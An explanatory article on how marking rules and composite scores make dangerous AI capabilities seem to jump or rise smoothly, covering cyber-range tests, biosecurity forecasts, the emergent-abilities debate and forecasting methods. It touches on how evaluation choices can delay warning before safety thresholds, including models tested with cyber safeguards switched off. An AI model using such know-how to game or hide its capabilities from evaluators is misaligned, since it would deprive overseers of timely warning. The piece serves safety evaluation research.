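# How combining capability scores can hide or create sudden jumps in dangerous AI abilities

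## Capability scores, composites and what counts as a jump

An AI capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model performs a set of tasks. Developers, governments and independent testers use these scores to track AI progress and, for some abilities, to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need new safeguards. To produce most published scores, testers run a model on many tasks, mark each attempt, and combine the marks into one number. Testers can choose among several reasonable ways to combine the marks, and the choice affects whether progress from one model to the next looks gradual or sudden.

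### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause serious harm, either by helping a person or by acting alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; deception; AI research and development; and autonomy without limits.

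Dangerous-capability tests grew out of ordinary benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, and the results are reported as one score. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a dangerous-capability test has to go further and measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given the money, materials and expertise the actor already has. For example, an actor who gets a flawless explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. Evaluators cannot safely stage the harm itself, so they mostly use tasks that stand in for parts of it.

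*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, describes one such set of tasks. Each task requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by attacking a web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It then used the success rates across the whole set to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

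AISI also runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Evaluators can score an attempt by the number of steps completed, or they can count only end-to-end successes, which complete all 32.

A task score is the mark a model gets on one task. A composite score is one number made by combining scores from several tasks or benchmarks. By this definition, a benchmark score is already a small composite, usually a plain average of its task scores. Larger composites, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combine whole benchmarks. Dangerous-capability results have mostly not been combined this way. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed testing framework, criticizes existing tests for covering a single capability, belonging to one vendor, or producing independent measurements that can't be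 combined into one profile.

### Why suddenness matters

These tests are partly meant to give early warning. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says that institutions that hear early about an emerging capability can build up defences and make better decisions about deployment, regulation and investment. AISI similarly says it tracks the rate of cyber progress as well as its level because governments need to prepare. Many safety policies also contain a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires new safeguards or a halt. The developer has time to build the safeguards if scores rise gradually towards the threshold, but if the score jumps past it between one model and the next, the developer finds out when the model already exists.

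This table gives an example with invented figures. Five successive models attempt many tasks in each of four skills, and each entry is the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | .50 | .40 | .30 | .05 |
| M2 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .10 |
| M3 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .15 |
| M4 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .70 |
| M5 | .90 | .80 | .70 | .80 |

Skills A, B and C rise by .10 with every model. Skill D rises by .05, .05, .55 and then .10. On a graph, A is a straight line, while D stays low and nearly flat until it rises sharply at M4.

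Suppose a policy sets a threshold of .90 on skill A, and a planner looks at the results just after M3. A stands at .70 and has been gaining .10 per model, so the planner expects M5 to reach the threshold, and it does. Now suppose the threshold is instead .70 on skill D, which stands at .15 and has been gaining .05 per model. At that pace, D would reach the threshold eleven models later, at M14, but it crosses at M4. The models and the planner's method are the same in both cases, so whether the planner gets any warning depends on which skill the threshold applies to.

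### Jumps, trend breaks and surprises

People who call AI progress "abrupt" can mean rather different things, and the differences matter to anyone who has to prepare.

A jump can mean a change between successive models that is much larger than the changes before it. "Emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear all at once as models grow, are supposed to be jumps of this kind. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looked for such jumps in the history of technology, describes a way to measure their size. The size is the progress since the last data point divided by the previous yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of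 more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large.

By the same arithmetic, skill D makes eleven models' worth of progress in one step at M4, which puts it ten models ahead of its earlier trend. If the models come out six months apart, that is a five-year discontinuity, which falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That threshold suits ships and cotton gins better than a field with several releases a year. A five-year jump would still matter to cyber defenders, who would lose five years of expected preparation time.

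*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports what looks like a real example. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. That same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The change in outcomes was about as large as it could be, but a count of solved runs doesn't show how far the earlier model got before it failed, so it can't establish that the underlying skill changed as sharply.

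A trend break is a lasting change in the slope of a score over time. A steeper slope is worse for planning than a single jump, because it shortens the warning before every later threshold, whereas a jump reduces warning time only once. A trend break also takes longer to recognise. AI Impacts adopts a faster trend only after two discontinuities in a row. In the invented table, skill D gains .10 at M5, twice its pace before the jump, but one reading after the jump is very weak evidence of a trend break.

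In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. In May 2026 AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. Results from more models would help settle the question, and so would harder tests. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set could not measure how much further its ability went. AISI later reported that raising the token limit, which lets models use more computing power, also changes how fast the frontier of AI appears to move.

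A series can contain both a jump and a trend break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. For three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as fast. For the fourth, the best fit was one straight line through all the models.

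The remaining meaning of "abrupt" is that a result arrives sooner than forecasters expected. This can happen even when scores rise steadily, if forecasters underestimated how fast they were rising. In the best-documented case, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

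The forecasters also considered this ability important. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached that level. Answering troubleshooting questions on a test falls short of making a virus, so the result does not show that the risk rose fivefold. It does show that specialists can be wrong by at least five years on a measure they themselves consider a warning sign. It is not evidence of a jump, because scores on the test may have risen smoothly, only much sooner than the specialists expected.

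### How big was the jump?

The order of the scores is enough to say that M4 is better than M3, but saying that the step from M3 to M4 was eleven times the usual size requires a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Many scales lack this property.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* summarises the standard classification of measurement scales, which comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the gap between 3 and 4 need not match the gap between 8 and 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal gaps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so ratios are meaningless and 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin or length in metres, has a true zero, so "twice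 as much" makes sense. Stevens sorted scales by how one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, one can stretch or squeeze the numbers in any way that keeps their order.

As a share of tasks completed, a success rate is on a ratio scale, like length in metres, so .80 is twice .40. But policymakers usually care about the ability behind that share, and going from .50 to .60 may not take as much added ability as going from .80 to .90. The last tasks may be far harder. If so, the success rate measures ability only on an ordinal scale, and any other numbers that preserve the order would measure it equally well.

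One alternative is to count successes per failure. Skill A, which rose evenly in the table, then scores 1, 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9. The models stay in the same order, but the straight line becomes a curve that bends sharply upwards, and its last step is three times the size of the one before. Skill D still jumps at M4 on this particular scale, from about 0.2 to 2.3. A claim that progress was steady therefore needs an interval scale just as much as a claim that it jumped.

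### Many quantities, one number

Even with a perfect scale for each skill, anyone who wants a single figure for M4 still has to combine four columns. Economists have worked on the same kind of problem for two centuries, because a price index combines many price changes into one rate of inflation. They call it the index-number problem.

The early solution was a fixed basket of goods: add up what the basket cost then and what it costs now, and divide. But which basket? Suppose that bread and rice each cost 1 last year, and a household bought 10 of each. This year bread costs 2, rice still costs 1, and the household has switched to 4 of bread and 16 of rice. Last year's basket has gone from 20 to 30, so prices rose by 50%. This year's basket would have cost 20 last year and costs 24 now, so prices rose by 20%. With $p$ for prices, $q$ for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years, the two indexes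 are

$$P_L = \frac{\sum p^1 q^0}{\sum p^0 q^0} \qquad\qquad P_P = \frac{\sum p^1 q^1}{\sum p^0 q^1}$$

The left-hand formula is the Laspeyres index and the right-hand one is the Paasche index. The economist Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls them equally plausible, but they generally give different answers. He argues for taking their geometric mean, which here gives about 34%. Others tried to choose between formulas by listing properties a good index should have. The tests Irving Fisher proposed remain the most widely used, according to the encyclopedia article *Index Numbers*. Diewert opens his chapter with a more skeptical view, Francis Edgeworth's 1888 remark that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes."

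Building a composite AI score involves nearly the same decisions that Diewert lists for a price index: which items to include, how to measure each, what weights to use and where to get them, and what kind of average to take. A weight here is how much the composite changes when one component changes by one unit. The aggregation rule is the formula for combining the components.

Choosing weights is harder for AI skills than for prices. A price index describes a definite set of purchases, and Diewert points out that this settles every question on the list except the last, the type of average. For example, the weight of bread is set by what households spend on it. There is no spending record for skill A and skill D, so their weights have to come from somewhere else, presumably from a judgement about how much each skill adds to the danger. People who disagree about that will disagree about the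 weights.

A plain average also requires that judgement. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) treats benchmarks as a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Adding up scores assumes that a gain on one task is comparable with a gain on any other, just as adding up people's happiness assumes a common unit of happiness. Methods that use only each task's ranking of the models don't need this assumption, but they discard the sizes of the gaps, so on skill D they would count the step from M2 to M3 the same as the step from M3 to M4.

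## How marking a single task can create a jump

The rule for marking a single task can create a jump even before anyone averages or ranks the scores. Many tests use all-or-nothing marking, which gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. When a correct answer needs many things to go right at once, and each of them improves steadily, the marks stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply.

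### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a job takes ten steps of the kind that skill A measures in the invented table, and one wrong step ruins the job. M1 gets a step right half the time, so it gets all ten right with probability .50 to the tenth power, or about .001. The same calculation gives these figures for the other models.

| Model | Each step right | All ten right | Gain | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
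| M1 | .50 | .001 | | |
| M2 | .60 | .006 | .005 | 6.2 |
| M3 | .70 | .028 | .022 | 4.7 |
| M4 | .80 | .107 | .079 | 3.8 |
| M5 | .90 | .349 | .241 | 3.2 |

An evaluator who gives one mark per correct step would report average scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of ten, a steady rise. An evaluator who marks only the finished job would report scores near zero for the first three models and then a steep rise. Under the second method, the gain at M5 is nearly seven times the average of the three gains before it, so it counts as a jump, even though the models' skill at the individual steps improved at a constant rate.

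On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the surge disappears. The success rate grows by factors of 6.2, 4.7, 3.8 and 3.2, so the curve is steepest at the beginning and then flattens. The logarithmic axis is better for anticipating the surge, but the ordinary axis is better for judging how much damage the models could do, because a rise from .001 to .006 adds only five successes per thousand attempts, while a rise from .107 to .349 adds about 240.

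A planner who has step scores for M1, M2 and M3 can even predict the results of M4 and M5 exactly, by extending the line to .80 and .90 and raising each to the tenth power. A planner who has only the marks for finished jobs would need a very large test to do the same, since M1 would succeed about ten times in 10,000 attempts. If each model gets 20 attempts, there is roughly an even chance that M1, M2 and M3 all score zero, which would leave the planner with no trend to extrapolate.

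This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and turn the formula around, to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the model completes a task of length $H$ with probability $s$ when

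$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The five invented models have a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 1, 1.4, 1.9, 3.1 and 6.6 steps, respectively. A model that gets 99% of steps right has the same chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Small gains in accuracy near the top of the scale therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models by giving each one a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, naming one word per turn, and asking it to keep a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

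Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Under all-or-nothing marking, the first mistake fails the whole run, so this effect mainly lowers partial-credit scores. Bigger models also made more mistakes after seeing their own, but reasoning models did not. The reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

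The formula is a rough guide. Long tasks are harder than it predicts when accuracy falls along the way, and easier when the model corrects its own errors. A new training method can also remove a weakness that appears only on long tasks, and scores on single steps would not predict this change.

### The emergent-abilities dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the argument over whether marking explains AI's sudden gains. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of calculations used in training), then did sharply better at 13 billion parameters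 (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases. They suggested that further scaling might bring more abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test for. That possibility is why the subject matters to people who worry about dangerous abilities.

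They also considered whether marking could explain the jumps. Requiring an exact match on a long answer, they wrote, could make small, compounding gains look like emergence. They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting text, on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks. Loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose marks stayed near chance. But they thought marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option instead of writing a long answer. They also couldn't use the loss to predict when marks would rise sharply.

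Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the marking explanation much further. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, $N$, grows, following the curve $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then $e$ raised to minus the loss. If the answer has $L$ tokens and the marker wants all of them right,

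$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}$$

This is the ten-step calculation with tokens as the steps. Schaeffer and colleagues also used token edit distance, which changes more gradually. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. This is roughly $L$ times the chance of getting a token wrong, so it falls in proportion to that chance as the model improves.

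"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same GPT-3 outputs by accuracy and by edit distance, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly with model size, while edit distance improved smoothly. Testing on many more problems showed that even the small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic beat chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length about as fast as the formula predicts. OpenAI offered only four model sizes, which is few for judging whether a curve is smooth, but the link between answer length and accuracy is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

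Schaeffer and colleagues ran a broader test using BIG-Bench. If emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should appear under most reasonable marking rules. They found that the jumps people had identified by hand appeared under only four of 39 rules, and that two all-or-nothing rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of them. This count is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't adjust for how often BIG-Bench uses each rule, and a rule used to mark most of the tasks would account for most of the jumps anyway. They also pointed out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, rule and model family that some would probably look like jumps by chance.

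Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since there is no chain of tokens to get right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the mark as a threshold on a hidden continuous score. If $Z_s$ is the score of a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the pass mark, the benchmark reports only the probability that $Z_s$ exceeds $\tau$. Suppose the hidden score follows a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 3. As the average rises steadily through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pass rate is .001, .02, .16, .50 and .84.

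Schaeffer and colleagues removed the cutoff by re-marking LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports experiments that created jumps deliberately. In one, small networks learned to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When a photograph counted as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability appeared suddenly for some cutoffs. In another, models that recognised handwritten characters improved gradually on single images but abruptly when success meant getting every image in a sequence right. A marking rule is therefore enough to produce a jump, though this doesn't prove that marking produced every case on the 2022 list.

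The public heard a stronger claim than the published paper makes. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested in a report that readers could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and stated explicitly that language models might still have real ones.

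### What partial credit measures

Partial credit may also measure something nobody wants. Jason Wei's reply to the sceptics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and any credit for 37 is arbitrary. Edit distance, counted in digits, would score 37 and 98 equally because each has one digit wrong. For many tasks, a nearly correct answer is similarly useless to the user. For example, a program may fail to run because of one wrong character.

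Wei granted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing result, but he had not seen substantial evidence that one could. He noted that GPT-4's loss on some tests was predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

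Calling a jump a "mirage" confuses whether the underlying skill changed abruptly with whether anyone could have predicted the change in scores. Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance helps answer the first question. Regulators mostly need an answer to the second, and a smooth curve redrawn after the large model exists does not show that anyone could have predicted the change.

### Abrupt changes under smooth marks

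Some abrupt changes remain under a different marking rule. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task that involves transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's loss on that text with its results on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same results, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, results improved smoothly from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school maths test GSM8K. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

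Du and colleagues re-marked MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score. The turning point stayed where it was. The Brier score did improve before that point, but never beyond .75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of .25:

$$(1-.25)^2 + 3 \times (.25)^2 = .75$$

A model's Brier score can fall toward .75, the guessing level, just because the model becomes less confident in its wrong answers. A smooth Brier curve like LaMDA's is therefore weak evidence of growing ability until someone compares it with that level.

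The result from Du and colleagues is better described as a trend break than a jump, because scores climbed gradually past the threshold. This is nearly as bad for a forecaster, who cannot tell from the flat scores before the threshold where the climb will start. Another developer also could not use the loss value of 2.2 as a warning threshold, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

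*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difficulty, which weakens the advice that the 2023 paper seemed to offer. It follows five families of models through each stage of marking a multiple-choice question. The marker starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer among everything it could write. The marker then considers only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

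Scores become less correlated with training compute mostly at the rescaling stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above .75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and for accuracy the share was lower still. Rescaling has this effect because it makes the score depend on the wrong options too. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of .4 on a question with four options. If it splits the rest evenly, each wrong option gets .2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining .6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, by amounts that vary enormously from question to question.

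The Brier score also uses the rescaled probabilities, and switching to it recovered almost none of the lost predictability. So a continuous mark can make a curve look smooth without making it easier to forecast. Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can flip an answer without any opposite shift to cancel it.

Later work has mostly confirmed that marking only partly explains sudden jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures of small models changing abruptly together. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also reports breakthroughs under continuous loss measures, and traces them to random differences between training runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work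 internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They leave open how to tell which abrupt changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

A real change inside a model can be gradual even when the model's behaviour changes suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learn modular arithmetic (adding numbers on a clock face). Such a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, and then its accuracy on new ones rises sharply. Researchers who analysed the finished network found that the mechanism for general addition had been growing steadily while accuracy on new examples was low and flat. But they could only develop a way to measure that growth once they knew what the finished mechanism looked like.

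### Forecasting the all-or-nothing result

Wei's challenge was to find something measurable in small models that predicts the hard result in large ones. For several years the results were discouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published attempts to predict benchmark results from loss and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a linear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

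Forecasts work better once an ability has begun to show. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error under three percentage points when predicting the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. But the fit used only models that already scored at least five points above chance. In the ten-step example, that would exclude M1, M2 and M3, so the planner would have to wait for M4.

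*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer to Wei so far. It keeps the all-or-nothing mark but makes the task easier. A small model that can't solve a maths problem alone may solve it after seeing part of a worked solution, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the hint gets longer. Adding hints acts much like adding scale, so the paper can fit one curve to small models with hints of many lengths and use it to predict a large model's accuracy without a hint.

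On GSM8K, a forecast using hints drew on models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times more. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within three percentage points. A standard forecast from the same small models, without hints, was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, including competition maths, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

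This shows that a score near zero can hide information that would predict a later surge. The method needs either a worked solution to each problem or a stronger model to act as teacher. The GSM8K forecast used both, and the teacher read the solution and influenced the small model's choice of words. Testers of dangerous abilities would have to write out solutions to dangerous tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the method to extend to long tasks that models carry out as agents, but they tested it only on questions with short answers.

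Other methods give shorter notice. Barez and colleagues describe one that uses fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task itself. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and the size of that shift predicts whether the ability will appear without fine-tuning in models with up to four times more compute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead monitors a single training run. It fixed a forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, where the predicted interval contained the moment of emergence in ten of ten cases for one and nine of ten for the other. Across 80 runs, the warning signal came about 84% of the way to that moment. A developer watching the run could still pause it, but defenders outside the company would have very little time.

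### When the jump is the fact that matters

A jump created by marking is an artefact when someone takes it as evidence that the underlying skill suddenly improved. At M5, the invented models got better at each step by .10, as they had before, so a claim that AI research had sped up would be false. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking such claims with a continuous score, tasks sorted by difficulty, and varied prompts. The GPT-3 arithmetic results suggest also using many more attempts, because part of the apparent jump came from tests too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

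The same jump reflects a real increase in danger when only a finished job does harm. M5 completes more than three times as many jobs as M4 from the same number of attempts, whatever the marking rule. Some multi-stage cyberattacks and laboratory procedures may be like this. For them, a smooth partial-credit score would mislead anyone who read M3's seven steps out of ten as 70% of the danger.

Few real tasks require success on a single unaided attempt, as the example does. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, needs only one success. The chance of getting at least one is .01 for M1, .06 for M2, .25 for M3, .68 for M4 and .99 for M5. The biggest gain now comes at M4, one model earlier than with a single attempt, although accuracy per step is unchanged. The danger also arrives earlier if a skilled accomplice takes over three of the ten steps. M3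 has a .08 chance of completing the other seven, compared with .03 for all ten. An all-or-nothing mark on one unaided attempt would miss both cases. Evaluators who want the mark to track harm have to decide how many attempts and how much help to allow the attacker, and when the jump appears depends on those choices.

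## How averaging and weighting hide a jump in one task

Averaging usually hides sudden jumps, unlike a marking rule that makes steady progress look sudden. When an evaluator combines many task scores into one number, a real jump in one skill affects only part of the total, so the composite may keep rising at almost the same pace as before.

### Many sudden steps make a smooth curve

Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, and the score on each skill jumps from 0 to 1 between one model and the next. If five skills jump with each new model, the average rises by .05 every time, which makes a straight line on a graph. The line is straight only because the jumps are spread evenly across models. If thirty skills jumped together, perhaps because of a new training method, the average would rise by .30. A smooth average is therefore good evidence against a broad, simultaneous jump, but almost no evidence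 about whether any one skill jumped.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea to explain why a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. The smooth fall follows a power law, which means that each doubling of the model's size cuts the loss that can still be removed by the same fraction.

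The theory assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first. The usefulness of the quanta also follows a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

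Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and the zeta function in the denominator just makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a prediction has an average loss of $b$ while the model lacks the quantum it needs, and $a$ once the model has it. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

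Learning a new quantum moves one term from the second sum to the first. The terms get steadily smaller, so the total falls along a smooth power law even though the model learns each quantum in one step. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the model's size, and loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent, $\alpha$.

Rare skills barely affect such an average. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about .083 for one family of language models. At that value, the thousandth quantum helps with roughly one prediction in 22,000, so average loss would hardly change when a model acquired it. Training loss is in effect a composite score that weights each skill by how often it helps predict text, and a skill that rarely helps can still be very dangerous.

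The best evidence for the theory comes from an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues designed to satisfy its assumptions. The task has 500 small puzzles, and solving each one means working out whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd or an even number. Some puzzles come up far more often than others. As the networks got more parameters or more data, they learned to solve each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly from the most frequent to the least, while average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a power law, but the evidence covers only data built to have the right structure.

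The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about ten million tokens of text. Loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues admit it may be simpler to suppose that the underlying learning is gradual too. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

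They also sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters by which of the model's parameters mattered for predicting them. Many clusters corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, plotting cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should give a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so a wide range of results would have counted as agreement.

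Later researchers have treated the theory as a useful approximation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on limited text. Scattered jumps add up to a smooth curve whatever caused them, so the point about averages doesn't depend on the theory.

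### Averages over training runs and test questions

An average over several training runs can hide a jump even in a single skill. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, varying their size and random starting point, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one size.

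For example, suppose every run scores either .10 or .80. If 30% of runs score .80 at one model size and 60% do at the next, the average rises from .31 to .52, though no actual model has either score. A developer who trains one model at each size may well see a jump from .10 to .80, which a planner following the average would not have expected.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether the model had learned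 to answer in the required format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects. The experiment also used a small, partly retrained model. Repeating it with the largest models would cost far too much, so it remains unclear how often their abilities depend on luck.

A benchmark average can also stay nearly the same while performance improves on some questions and worsens on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of meaningless invented words in front of benchmark questions and compared eight models' answers with and without them. Using their data, Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calculated a median change in overall score of .0068 across 32 model-benchmark pairs. The median change per question, ignoring direction, was .0678, about ten times as large.

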